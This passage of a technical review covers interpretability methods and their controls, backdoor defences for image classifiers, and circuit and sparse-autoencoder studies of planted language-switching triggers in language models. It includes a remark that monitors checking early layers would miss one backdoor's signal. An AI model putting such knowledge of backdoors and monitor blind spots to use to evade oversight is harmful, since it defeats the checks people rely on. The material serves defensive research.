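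Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found alternative circuits in GPT-2. They used training to select connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that could do the Mary-and-John task with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both chose the right name every time.

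Each circuit also looked necessary. With only the connections outside a circuit, the model's accuracy fell to about 46%, close to guessing between the two names. Yet those connections included more than 90% of the other circuit, which worked perfectly alone. Either the few connections the two circuits share are crucial, or the connections outside both circuits interfere. So a model can fail without a circuit even though a different circuit can do the task.

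Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 normally supports the task through many different mechanisms that share few connections. It is hard to be sure of this from their experiments, because they searched among about 32,500 connections and tested the ones they selected with everything else set to zero. A circuit that can do the task under those conditions may not be the one the intact model uses.

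Whether an explanation needs to be unique depends on what it is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may be good enough, even if it isn't unique, if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it. But when someone is trying to remove a behaviour, such as a backdoor, another group of neurons could still produce it.

### Self-repair

Ablation can also make an important group look unimportant, because other components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer of a language model and found that another layer compensated for part of the loss. This happened although the models were trained without dropout, which teaches a network to cope with randomly missing parts.

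Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single attention heads. If a head's output directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next word, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. They found self-repair in several model families, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

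Some of this compensation is a side effect of the model rescaling the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the logits. Ablating a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect. They advise against zero ablation partly because it can cause an especially large change in the stream's size.

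Another cause is neurons that partly cancel the output of earlier components. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head studied closely, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

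Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of cancellation explains self-repair in general. They asked four models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. They then gradually shifted the activations of these core neurons from their values on a true statement towards those on a matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of later units to the verdict.

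The contributions of 68 of the 81 later units changed roughly linearly with the core signal. Most of the 68 were "counterweights", which oppose the verdict in the intact model and oppose it less as the core signal weakens. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B went from lowering the verdict's margin by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9. The compensators are already active before ablation, which only reduces the signal they were opposing, so no mechanism needs to detect the damage and switch on.

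The size of the apparent repair also depends on how the analyst ablates. Zero isn't necessarily halfway between a neuron's "true" and "false" activations, so setting a core neuron to zero might weaken its signal on one statement and reverse it on another. Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and chose units with readable links to words about truth and falsehood, so the explanation may not cover every case. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to rescaling, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The difference may arise because swapping in a realistic activation changes the stream's size less than removing a whole head does.

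Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* how patching in both directions can reveal backups. If either of two neurons is enough to make a model choose "are" over "is", patching one neuron's activation from "The parent" into "The parents" has no effect, because the other neuron still produces "are". Patching either neuron from "The parents" into "The parent" does produce "are", so this direction identifies both. If the model needs both neurons, patching one at a time from "The parent" into "The parents" identifies them, but patching in the opposite direction misses them.

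### Controls for a claim about a group

Comparing a group with random neurons rules out only the simplest alternative explanation, that changing any neurons would have the same effect. Other claims about groups need further controls.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Change random neurons in the same layers | Changing any neurons would have this effect |
| Change other neurons that do equal damage | Any equally harmful change would have this effect |
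| Resample from similar inputs with different content | The group only supplies a constant signal |
| Patch from inputs with unrelated content | Any foreign activation would change the answer |
| Repeat the selection with scrambled labels | The selection method finds influential neurons whatever they represent |
| Test subsets of the group | The group includes neurons the effect doesn't need |
| Search again with a penalty for overlap | The group is one of several (only if the search finds no other) |
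| Ablate the group, then score the other neurons again | Backups hide part of the group's importance |
| Test new wordings, examples and tasks | The result holds only for the inputs used to find the group |
| Run the whole method on an untrained network | The method produces plausible explanations for any network |

Comparing a group with others whose removal does similar damage is a much stricter test than comparing it with random neurons, whose removal often does almost nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searched 5,000 random sets of three attention heads for the 16 most similar to GPT-2's main name heads in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Removing the real name heads let the method detect their backups with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the matched sets gave a score of only 0.40. The score therefore depended on which heads were removed, not just on the amount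 of damage.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) supports using scrambled labels as a control. It studies whether models' explanations of their answers use a misleading hint that influenced those answers. In one model, changing activations along a direction that encoded the hint affected the explanation more than changing them along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The equivalent control for a neuron group would be to shuffle which content goes with which input and select the neurons again. Eftekharizadeh also recommends checking how far each intervention moves the activations, since a larger change may have a larger effect regardless of what it represents.

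*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. This is the reason to include an untrained network in the test. The paper is named after a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found apparent responses to social scenes in a dead salmon.

To test whether one group acts through another, an analyst also has to change both. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, did this for two connected attention heads in GPT-2's name circuit. They compared the model's output in four runs, holding the later head at its normal value or a replacement value, with and without a change to the earlier head. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size.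 This suggests that the earlier head influences the later head's contribution by changing the later head's output. If both heads fed into a third component that needed them together, the later head's effect should have depended more on the earlier head. Kadu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, but the same four runs could help test whether the "Dallas" neurons in the Texas circuit act through the "Texas" neurons.

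## Finding backdoor neurons in image classifiers

Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can compare each neuron's activation on an image with and without it. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, call the average change the neuron's trigger-activated change:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_k=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\lVert F_k(x)-F_k(\delta(x))\rVert_2$$

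Here $F_k(x)$ is the activation map of neuron $k$ on image $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same image with the trigger added. In a ResNet-18 classifier with a planted backdoor, a few neurons in some layers scored far higher than the rest. The score uses no gradients or ablation, so a neuron could score highly without affecting the classifier's output.

A defender who doesn't have the trigger has to reason from what a backdoor is likely to do to a network. A neuron that detects the trigger should be inactive on clean images. The backdoor also has to override everything else in the picture, so activating such a neuron should raise the score of the same label on almost any image. And since a few pixels can change the predicted label, some neurons are probably unusually sensitive to small changes. The main defences build on these expectations.

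### Quiet neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, looked for neurons that stay inactive on clean images. Their method records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer over a set of clean validation images, then prunes the neurons one by one, starting with the least active. Pruning a neuron is much like permanently zero-ablating it. The method stops when accuracy on the clean images falls below a chosen limit.

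They tried this on three backdoored networks: a face recogniser with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger, a recogniser of spoken digits with a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector with a Post-it note. Pruning the first neurons affected neither clean accuracy nor the attack's success. Pruning the next ones reduced the attack's success without hurting clean accuracy, and after that clean accuracy began to fall. The attack's success dropped sharply only once 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. So the method can remove a backdoor without isolating the neurons responsible for it, because many of the pruned neurons were inactive with or without the trigger.

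Pruning alone did not always remove the backdoor, so they added fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. The table shows how often each attack still worked. For traffic signs, any wrong answer counted as a successful attack.

| Network | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 44% | 2% |
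| Traffic signs | 99% | 35% | 92% | 29% |

With both pruning and fine-tuning, accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.2 percentage points, and it rose for traffic signs. Fine-tuning alone can fail because neurons that are inactive on clean images have gradients close to zero, so training on those images barely changes their weights. Pruning alone can fail if the backdoor relies on neurons that clean images also activate, but fine-tuning can change those neurons.

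### Driving one neuron at a time

An inactive neuron may be useless rather than part of a backdoor. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) used a more specific sign in *ABS* (Artificial Brain Stimulation). They looked for a neuron that pushes every image towards the same label when its activation is high. Their method needs the network and one clean image for each label.

The method runs the network on an image and varies one neuron's activation, holding the other neurons in its layer at their normal values, while recording every label's logit. In a ReLU network, each logit is a piecewise linear function of that activation. Computing this function exactly took hours for a large network, so the method samples it at selected points instead.

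To score a neuron, they measure the most it can raise each label's logit on each image from the other classes. For each label, they keep the smallest of these rises, since a backdoor should work on all the images. The neuron's score is the gap between its highest label and its second highest. Suppose a neuron can raise the "airplane" logit by 6, 5 and 7 on three images, and the "truck" logit by 2, 1 and 3. The smallest rises are 5 and 1, so the neuron scores 4. They use the gap because a neuron for an ordinary feature often raises the logits of several labels at once.

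The ten highest-scoring neurons are only candidates, so for each one the method searches for a small pattern that strongly activates that neuron while leaving the rest of its layer unchanged. Such a pattern is usually hard to find for an ordinary neuron, because whatever activates it in an image also activates others. If stamping the pattern on other clean images makes the network assign most of them the same label, the network probably has a backdoor, and the pattern is an estimate of the trigger.

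Liu, Lee and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean networks. In the backdoored networks, the best pattern made the network assign the target label to at least 77% of the images, and usually to all of them. The best pattern was much less effective in most clean networks, but in a few it reached 80%. Two of the patterns from clean networks looked like antlers and made the networks label images "deer". Most of the deer in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, have antlers, and the networks had learned to rely on them.

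A strong natural feature can therefore produce internal behavior that looks like a backdoor's. The margin between backdoored and clean networks is also smaller than it seems for CIFAR-10, because one image per label gives at most ten images. Some backdoored networks scored 90%, only one image more than the highest-scoring clean networks.

The method still improved on Neural Cleanse, an earlier defence that searches for a small trigger for each label without looking at individual neurons. With triggers covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of backdoors when it had all 50,000 training images and 20% with one image per label.

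Liu, Lee and colleagues assume that stimulating a single neuron is enough to raise the network's score for the attacker's label. In their backdoored networks, an average of two to eight of the ten suspect neurons, depending on the dataset and architecture, produced patterns about as effective as the best one. The assumption held, but the backdoor rarely seemed to depend on only one neuron.

### Worst-case changes to the weights

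In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) found that altering neurons disrupts backdoored networks more easily than clean ones. They scaled each neuron's weights and constant term up or down by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that most harmed performance on clean images. Under the same limit, two backdoored networks made more mistakes than a clean one. Most of their mistakes were the attacker's chosen label, even though no image contained the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the changes activating trigger neurons that would otherwise be almost inactive.

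Their defence uses 500 clean images to learn a mask $m$, which gives each neuron a number between 0 (remove) and 1 (keep):

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,\,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big]$$

$L$ is the loss on the clean images, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and constant terms, and $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's number. The inner maximisation finds the most harmful changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ within the limit $\epsilon$. The outer minimisation then adjusts the mask to make those changes less harmful, while the first term keeps the network accurate without them. Wu and Wang set $\epsilon$ to 0.4, so the weights of a neuron with a mask of 1 can vary between 60% and 140% of their normal size. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, which puts most of the emphasis on the worst case. In practice,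 they alternate single steps of the maximisation and minimisation, then prune every neuron whose mask is below 0.2.

Averaged over six attacks on CIFAR-10, pruning without fine-tuning reduced attack success from 97.6% to 1.2% and clean accuracy from 94.0% to 92.5%. For an attack that blends a faint pattern into the whole image, the method pruned 233 of ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons, or about 5%. Without the worst-case term, no mask came close to 0, so optimizing for clean accuracy alone does little to identify neurons to prune.

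A more thorough search for harmful changes made the result worse. With ten steps per search instead of one, at the same limit, the method pruned 296 neurons but left attack success at 31%. Wu and Wang think that such strong changes make too many neurons look suspicious, and clean networks have sensitive neurons too. The number of neurons that need pruning also depends on the layer. In a four-layer network for handwritten digits, pruning two neurons in the second layer cut attack success to 0.43%, while pruning 150 in a later layer left it at 4.42% and reduced accuracy much more.

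### Outliers in the weights

Zheng and colleagues needed no images at all. They reasoned that a neuron that detects a small trigger must magnify small changes in the image. The largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input is its Lipschitz constant. The exact constant is hard to compute for a neuron deep inside a network, but the weights give an upper bound:

$$\lVert F_k^{(l)}\rVert_{\mathrm{Lip}}\le\lVert w_k^{(l)}\rVert\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma(W^{(i)})$$

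$\sigma(W)$ is the most that a layer's weight matrix can stretch any vector, and $w_k^{(l)}$ contains the weights of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. The product over earlier layers is the same for every neuron in a layer, so only the neuron's own weights matter when comparing them. For a convolutional neuron, Zheng and colleagues reshape the filter into a matrix $W_k^{(l)}$ and prune the neuron if

$$\sigma(W_k^{(l)})>\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)}$$

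where $\mu^{(l)}$ and $s^{(l)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values in the layer. If the mean is 2, the standard deviation 0.5 and $u=3$, the method prunes every neuron above 3.5.

In the backdoored ResNet-18, this bound correlated strongly with the trigger-activated change, and most of the neurons with extreme changes also had unusually high bounds. These results are the main evidence that the method removes the right neurons. The bound describes a worst case over all possible inputs and does not show what a neuron detects.

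The choice of $u$ is a weak point. The experiments used 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Values of 3 to 4 worked for most architectures on CIFAR-10, but the best value for VGG-16 was about 9. Without the trigger, a defender can't tell which value is right. A defender could lower $u$ until clean accuracy starts to fall, since attack success usually fell first, but this would require clean images after all.

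### Attack success and accuracy after pruning

Zheng and colleagues compared these pruning methods on ResNet-18. Each figure in the table is an average over seven attacks.

| Method | Clean images used | CIFAR-10: accuracy / attack success | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | none | 94.0% / 98.7% | 63.4% / 97.5% |
| Fine-Pruning | 500 or 1,000 | 90.8% / 39.3% | 59.0% / 47.2% |
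| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 500 or 1,000 | 92.5% / 18.2% | 60.9% / 17.6% |
| Channel-Lipschitz pruning | none | 93.4% / 2.8% | 62.4% / 1.9% |

The method that uses no data surprisingly did best, but the comparison probably overstates its lead. Adversarial Neuron Pruning did badly on CIFAR-10 mainly because of one attack, which shifts every class to the next one and still succeeded 86% of the time after pruning. Three of its seven CIFAR-10 results also match another defence's to two decimal places, for both accuracy and attack success, which looks like a copying error. One of the three is for the standard BadNets attack, where Zheng and colleagues report 5.4% attack success after pruning, while Wu and Wang had reported 0.45%.

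The older method, Fine-Pruning, works much better against some attacks than others, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, it reduced attack success to 1% for an attack that slightly warps the image, but left it at 93% for one that poisons the training data without changing any labels. Wu and Wang point out that Fine-Pruning prunes only the last convolutional layer and follows a rule of thumb, whereas their method can prune neurons anywhere.

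These figures date from 2022 and come from one fairly small architecture. In their 2025 survey, Abbasi and colleagues list the lack of standard benchmarks across vision tasks as one of the field's main gaps. They also find that many older defences work well against a fixed patch but poorly against triggers that differ from image to image and backdoors that an attacker inserts by editing the weights directly.

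### Clustering inputs instead of neurons

Activation Clustering groups inputs, not neurons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes it as a way to check training data for poisoned examples. The method takes all the examples with one label, records the activations of the last hidden layer, reduces their dimensionality, and uses k-means to split them into two clusters. If some "speed limit" images are really stop signs with a sticker as the trigger, the network labels them "speed limit" because it detects stop-sign features together with the sticker. It labels genuine speed limit signs for a different reason, so the poisoned images' activations should form a separate cluster.

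K-means returns two clusters whether or not the data is poisoned, so the defender has to judge whether the split indicates poisoning. A high silhouette score is one sign that it does. But in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), which studies backdoor-like weaknesses that arise without an attacker, clean sets and sets containing triggered images had overlapping scores, and many clean sets scored among the highest. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) adds that the clusters don't separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in a CIFAR-10 image.

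Clustering and pruning both failed against a more recent attack on motion-sensor data. In *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, Chathoth and Lee (2025) slightly altered phone recordings of activities such as walking and sitting, each in a different way. When they clustered the last-layer activations of all recordings the classifier assigned to one activity, both clusters contained genuine and altered recordings. After pruning, the attack still succeeded 98% of the time.

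However, Chathoth and Lee trained a separate network to find input changes that would fool the classifier. They never modified the classifier itself, so there were no planted neurons for pruning to remove. Their result shows that altered inputs need not form their own cluster, but it provides little evidence about whether pruning can remove a real backdoor.

#### Active paths in an intrusion detector

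Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, also cluster inputs, but then trace the result back through the network. They trained a small neural network with 121 input features to separate malicious from harmless network traffic. Their trigger was an unusual value of a packet's "time to live", a counter that limits how long a packet can travel. They put the trigger in 1% of the data and labelled the malicious examples in that 1% as harmless.

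To find the trigger, they multiply each input feature by its gradient, which gives the feature's contribution to the prediction. They then cluster the examples that the network classifies as harmless by these contributions. In the first experiment, one cluster contained 3,233 examples, all with a maximum time to live of 66. The other contained nearly 39,000 examples, only three with that value. Time to live was also the feature whose contribution differed most between the clusters, so an analyst could use this difference to identify the trigger.

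An active path is a chain of weights leading from an input feature to the output through neurons that are switched on. Høyheim and colleagues compared the paths that each cluster uses often, then zeroed the first-layer weights leading from the trigger's feature into the suspicious paths. The table shows the share of malicious traffic the network detected.

| Trigger | Without trigger, before / after | With trigger, before / after |
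|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.3% / 90.9% | 5.2% / 90.9% |
| Two features | 90.9% / 90.9% | 0.0% / 90.5% |

The repair required no retraining and barely affected performance on clean traffic. But the method needs data that contains the trigger, which someone who downloads a finished network may not have. The trigger was also easy to spot, because the normal values ranged only from 62 to 64. Høyheim and colleagues tested one dataset with backdoors they had planted themselves, and they say the method can't distinguish a backdoor from strong overfitting. An analyst has to know that time to live should not decide whether traffic is harmless. The researchers think the method could extend to convolutional networks, but have not tried it on images.

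### A verdict on the whole network

A user deciding whether to trust a downloaded classifier may only need to know whether it has a backdoor, not which neurons are responsible. In *DeBUGCN*, Vartak, Hossain and Oates (2025) train a second network to label whole classifiers as clean or backdoored. They turn a classifier's last layer into a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as edges, and describe each node by statistics such as the mean and maximum of its weights. In some versions they add a graph of the first convolutional layer. A graph convolutional network, which combines information from connected nodes, then labels the classifier. In principle, the order of the neurons doesn't affect the result, and the network still reached 94% after they swapped 1,000 random pairs of neurons in each handwritten-digit classifier.

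Checking a new classifier requires only its weights, but training the detector requires hundreds of classifiers already labelled as clean or backdoored. The best versions of the detector were right 98.4% to 99.9% of the time on networks that Vartak and colleagues trained. But all the backdoored networks for a given dataset used the same kind of coloured square as a trigger and the same wrong label, so the attacks in testing were nearly the same as those in training.

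A public collection of 752 traffic-sign classifiers, made for the US government's TrojAI programme, is a better test because its triggers vary in shape, size and colour. The best version was 85.4% accurate on it, whereas always answering "backdoored" would be right about 55% of the time. Vartak and colleagues chose that version from many by its test accuracy, so a user should probably expect somewhat lower accuracy.

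### Few circuits so far

Most defences for image classifiers rank neurons individually, so the only group they identify is the set of neurons they remove. They don't sort these neurons by function or measure how they affect one another. These methods work less well when a backdoor is spread over many neurons, because no single neuron has to stand out.

Very few studies seem to trace a backdoor in an image classifier as a circuit of neuron groups. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) comes fairly close. It uses the trigger to find a direction in the activations that represents the backdoor, then removes the backdoor by intervening on that direction. But it leaves deriving backdoor circuits to future work, even for a defender who knows the trigger.

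Existing tools for mapping groups of neurons would have trouble finding backdoor neurons without triggered images. NeurFlow uses a baseline of zero, so a neuron that outputs zero on every image the user supplies gets a score of zero and is left out of the diagram. With triggered images, the same method might show which earlier neurons detect the parts of the trigger and how their signals combine.

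The stimulation results suggest this is worth trying. If several neurons can each produce the attacker's label, they may be backups for one another, and ablating one neuron at a time could miss them all. Liu, Lee and colleagues note that their method could drive several neurons together with little change to the code, but that the search would be much larger. ResNet-18's 4,810 neurons already form about 11.6 million pairs.

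## Tracing backdoors inside language models

A backdoor is easiest to study inside a language model when researchers know its trigger and can measure its effect. The backdoors mapped in the most detail are in Gaperon, a family of French and English models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining, the phase in which a model learns from general text. If an English passage ends with a particular three-word Latin phrase, the model continues in French, while another Latin phrase makes it continue in German.

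A defender might want to spot an input that contains a trigger, find out whether a model has an unknown backdoor, or remove a backdoor. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. The Gaperon studies all start from a known trigger, so they are mainly relevant to spotting triggered inputs and removing backdoors.

### From Latin to French

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model by patching. They ran the model once with the trigger and once with noise in place of the trigger's nine tokens. They then copied one component's activation from the triggered run into the noisy one and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

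$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}-LD_{\text{noise}}}{LD_{\text{trigger}}-LD_{\text{noise}}}\times 100\%$$

$LD$ is the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words. Its median was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A component that raised it from −0.9 to 3.1 would have a recovery of 4/6.4, or about 62%.

In layers 3 to 7 of the model's 32 (counting from 0), attention heads gather information about the trigger at its last token. Many heads contribute, with none recovering more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten together recovering 20–25%.

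Shuffling the trigger's nine tokens nearly always breaks it, but shuffling its three words usually doesn't. Four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, compared with 98.9% for the original order, while the complete reversal worked 70% of the time. The model therefore learned a broader trigger than the one its developers planted. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together, which would give the same sum in any order.

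From layer 8 to layer 30, the residual stream at that last token carries the signal. To see what form it takes, Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the end. Replacing the residual stream at that position in any layer still eliminated nearly all of the effect, so the signal was present throughout. A monitor that checks for French in earlier layers would therefore miss this backdoor.

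Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's own direction for French, which is more than their evidence shows. As they acknowledge, their sentence pairs didn't yield a stable French direction in layers 16 to 29 to compare the signal with. They also call the last token a bottleneck, but this partly follows from the set-up. Every prompt ended with the trigger, so only the last position could contain information about the whole phrase, and the model predicts the next word from that position.

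The MLP block in the last layer then converts the signal into a preference for French words, and patching it gives a recovery of about 62%. Attention in layer 17 adds about 22%, but this figure varies a lot between prompts, and follow-up tests didn't clarify what the attention does. Kulumba and colleagues patched the last MLP as a whole, so the result doesn't identify a group of neurons within it.

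They also checked whether the noise had distorted their results, since it made the model produce repeated characters or fragments of code in 6 of 10 sample outputs. Replacing the noise with common English words changed the recovery of the last MLP by at most about 3 points. The replacement mattered much more in early layers. Restoring the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words, probably because the noise gave later heads no coherent input.

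### Reusing the language heads

A planted behaviour could have its own machinery or use parts the model already has. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) compared the attention heads that respond to Gaperon's triggers with those that handle output language in ordinary text. To find the trigger heads, they patched activations from prompts with the real trigger into prompts with fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the language heads, they patched activations from prompts with a French opening into prompts with an English one, keeping the French continuation the same. They did the same for German.

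Lasnier and colleagues kept the ten strongest heads from each search. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists shared five heads for French and six for German. Across all model sizes, the smallest overlap was three heads. Unrelated lists would usually share none. They conclude that the triggers work through existing language components instead of new circuits.

Their ablation test supports this for German, where removing the shared heads made the right continuation much harder to predict than removing random heads did. For French, removing the shared heads had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that French is a default mode for these models because they saw so much of it in training. Four to seven of the ten trigger heads were not among the top language heads, so a trigger may combine language heads with some heads of its own.

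In both studies, the model recognises the trigger early, but the findings differ on what happens later. Three heads that stood out in both of Lasnier and colleagues' French searches are in layers 27 and 30. Kulumba and colleagues found no clear positive contribution from any single component between layers 8 and 30, apart from the unstable one in layer 17. The difference may come from the measurements, since one study used fake triggers and average activations, while the other used noise and activations from individual prompts.

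If backdoors generally work by reusing existing components, defences that look for unusual activity can miss them. For example, pruning defences for image classifiers often look for neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, but a language head is active on ordinary text. Reuse also makes backdoors harder to remove. Kulumba and colleagues saw that disrupting the trigger's last position could make the model write nonsense, though they didn't measure how often.

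It is still unknown whether harmful backdoors reuse ordinary parts in the same way. In a 2025 experiment, Baker and Babu-Saheer compared a clean and a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-3B and found changes in attention in the later layers. Lasnier and colleagues object that comparing two models mixes the trigger's circuit with everything else that poisoning changed. Comparing real and fake triggers within one model avoids this.

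### Detecting a trigger and controlling its effect

The circuit studies show where the signal travels, but disrupting a whole position in the network is a crude way to stop it. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, used sparse autoencoders to look for smaller targets. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of the two smaller Gaperon models, then compared each feature's activity on three kinds of text:

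- English prompts ending with the trigger.
- Ordinary requests to translate English into French or German.
- Random samples of the pretraining data, without any triggers.

The translation requests matter because a feature that represents French output would fire on them too. A feature that distinguishes triggered prompts from both other kinds of text is more likely to be specific to the trigger.

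They scored each feature by precision $P$, the share of its firings that were on triggers, and recall $R$, the share of triggers on which it fired. The F1 score combines the two:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A feature with a high F1 is a detector. Antoun and colleagues call it a causal handle only if it also passes one of two intervention tests. In the ablation test, they replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set the top ten candidate features to zero, and count how often triggered prompts still switch language. In the steering test, they add a feature's direction $d_j$ to the activation $x$ on prompts without a trigger:

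$$x' = x+\alpha\, m_j\, d_j$$

Here $m_j$ is roughly the feature's highest activation on ordinary prompts and $\alpha$ sets the strength. If the model then writes in the target language, the feature is enough to produce the behaviour. The table gives the best results at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model for SAEs trained on text with extra trigger examples. Within each row of the table, the F1 score and the two test results may come from different SAEs.

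| Trigger | Activations studied | F1 | Untriggered prompts switched by steering | Drop in triggered switching after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
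| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

All three sites have features that detect the triggers almost perfectly, but only those in the residual stream control the behaviour. In the best French case, ablation cut the rate of French output from 82% to 3%, and most of the text returned to English. Much of this effect came from one feature. Ablating a single feature lowered the rate by up to 67 percentage points for French and 90 for German.

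The circuit explains why the residual stream did better. By layer 15, the early heads have already written the trigger signal into the stream. An attention or MLP block at that layer adds only its own contribution, which may reflect the trigger without carrying it forward. Ablating a feature of that contribution doesn't remove the signal already in the stream.

The choice of layers also limits the comparison. In the 8-billion-parameter model, Antoun and colleagues tested attention and MLP features only at layers 15 and 26, but the circuit work points to attention in layers 3 to 7 and the MLP in layer 31, where such features might have had more effect. Their MLP features also describe the block's output, so the result isn't evidence about individual neurons.

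Some of Antoun and colleagues' findings depend on which SAE they used. Two of the four residual-stream SAEs at layer 15 lost so much of the trigger signal that using their reconstructions, even without ablating any features, largely stopped the language switch, and they excluded ablations with those SAEs. An SAE with a different design detected the French trigger just as well, but ablating its features reduced French output by at most 6 points.

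A high F1 also doesn't show that a feature is specific to one trigger, because the comparison texts for French did not include the German trigger. In the SAE with the best French result, the same feature was the top detector for both triggers. The larger model had such shared detectors in 13 of the 27 layers that allowed a comparison, while the smaller model had none.

#### Features that only reflect the answer

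After the last MLP, at layer 31, the best French feature has a recall of 95% but a precision of only 19% (F1 0.32). It mostly promotes common French words. Activation times gradient ranked it among the 20 most important features on 92% of prompts. But steering the top features at this layer produced French at most 3% of the time, and ablating them raised the rate of French from 71% to 77%, when it was meant to lower it. Earlier computation has already determined that the output will be French, and these features are signs of that. Someone relying on importance scores alone would have picked them as good targets for removal.

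#### Why was German harder to induce?

Antoun and colleagues could use these SAEs to suppress the German switch but hardly ever to induce it. They suggest that the model knows too little German, which made up less than 1% of its training data. But when they trained SAEs on text without triggers, one feature steered 93% of ordinary prompts into German. So the model can write German when steered in a suitable direction, and perhaps the trigger-enriched SAEs didn't learn that direction.

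The researchers present the trigger-free SAEs as an approximation to a blind audit, in which the analyst doesn't know the trigger. These SAEs contained good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German at layer 15. But the researchers used triggered prompts to pick out those features, so an auditor without the trigger would have the same features and no way to tell which ones to look at.

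### Looking for a backdoor without the trigger

An auditor who has the original model can look for a backdoor introduced during finetuning by checking what changed. Neurons are convenient for this because finetuning starts from the base model's weights, so each neuron can be compared directly with its earlier version. It also helps if neurons are easy to interpret, and Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once.

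In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared finetuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron. Some of the finetuned models had backdoors, some had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, and some had picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. Shone and Dunlap used the differences to find the neurons behind the trained behaviour and to build auditing methods that work from the weights. These neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Finetuning tended to reuse functions that neurons already had from pretraining, much as Gaperon's triggers reuse language heads.

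They also compared neurons with trained classifiers and steering vectors. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons without labelled examples, using their outputs, automatic descriptions and the passages that activate them most. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled data. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained ones. The detection result doesn't carry over directly to triggers, because a trigger can be a harmless phrase that a search for harmful text would miss.

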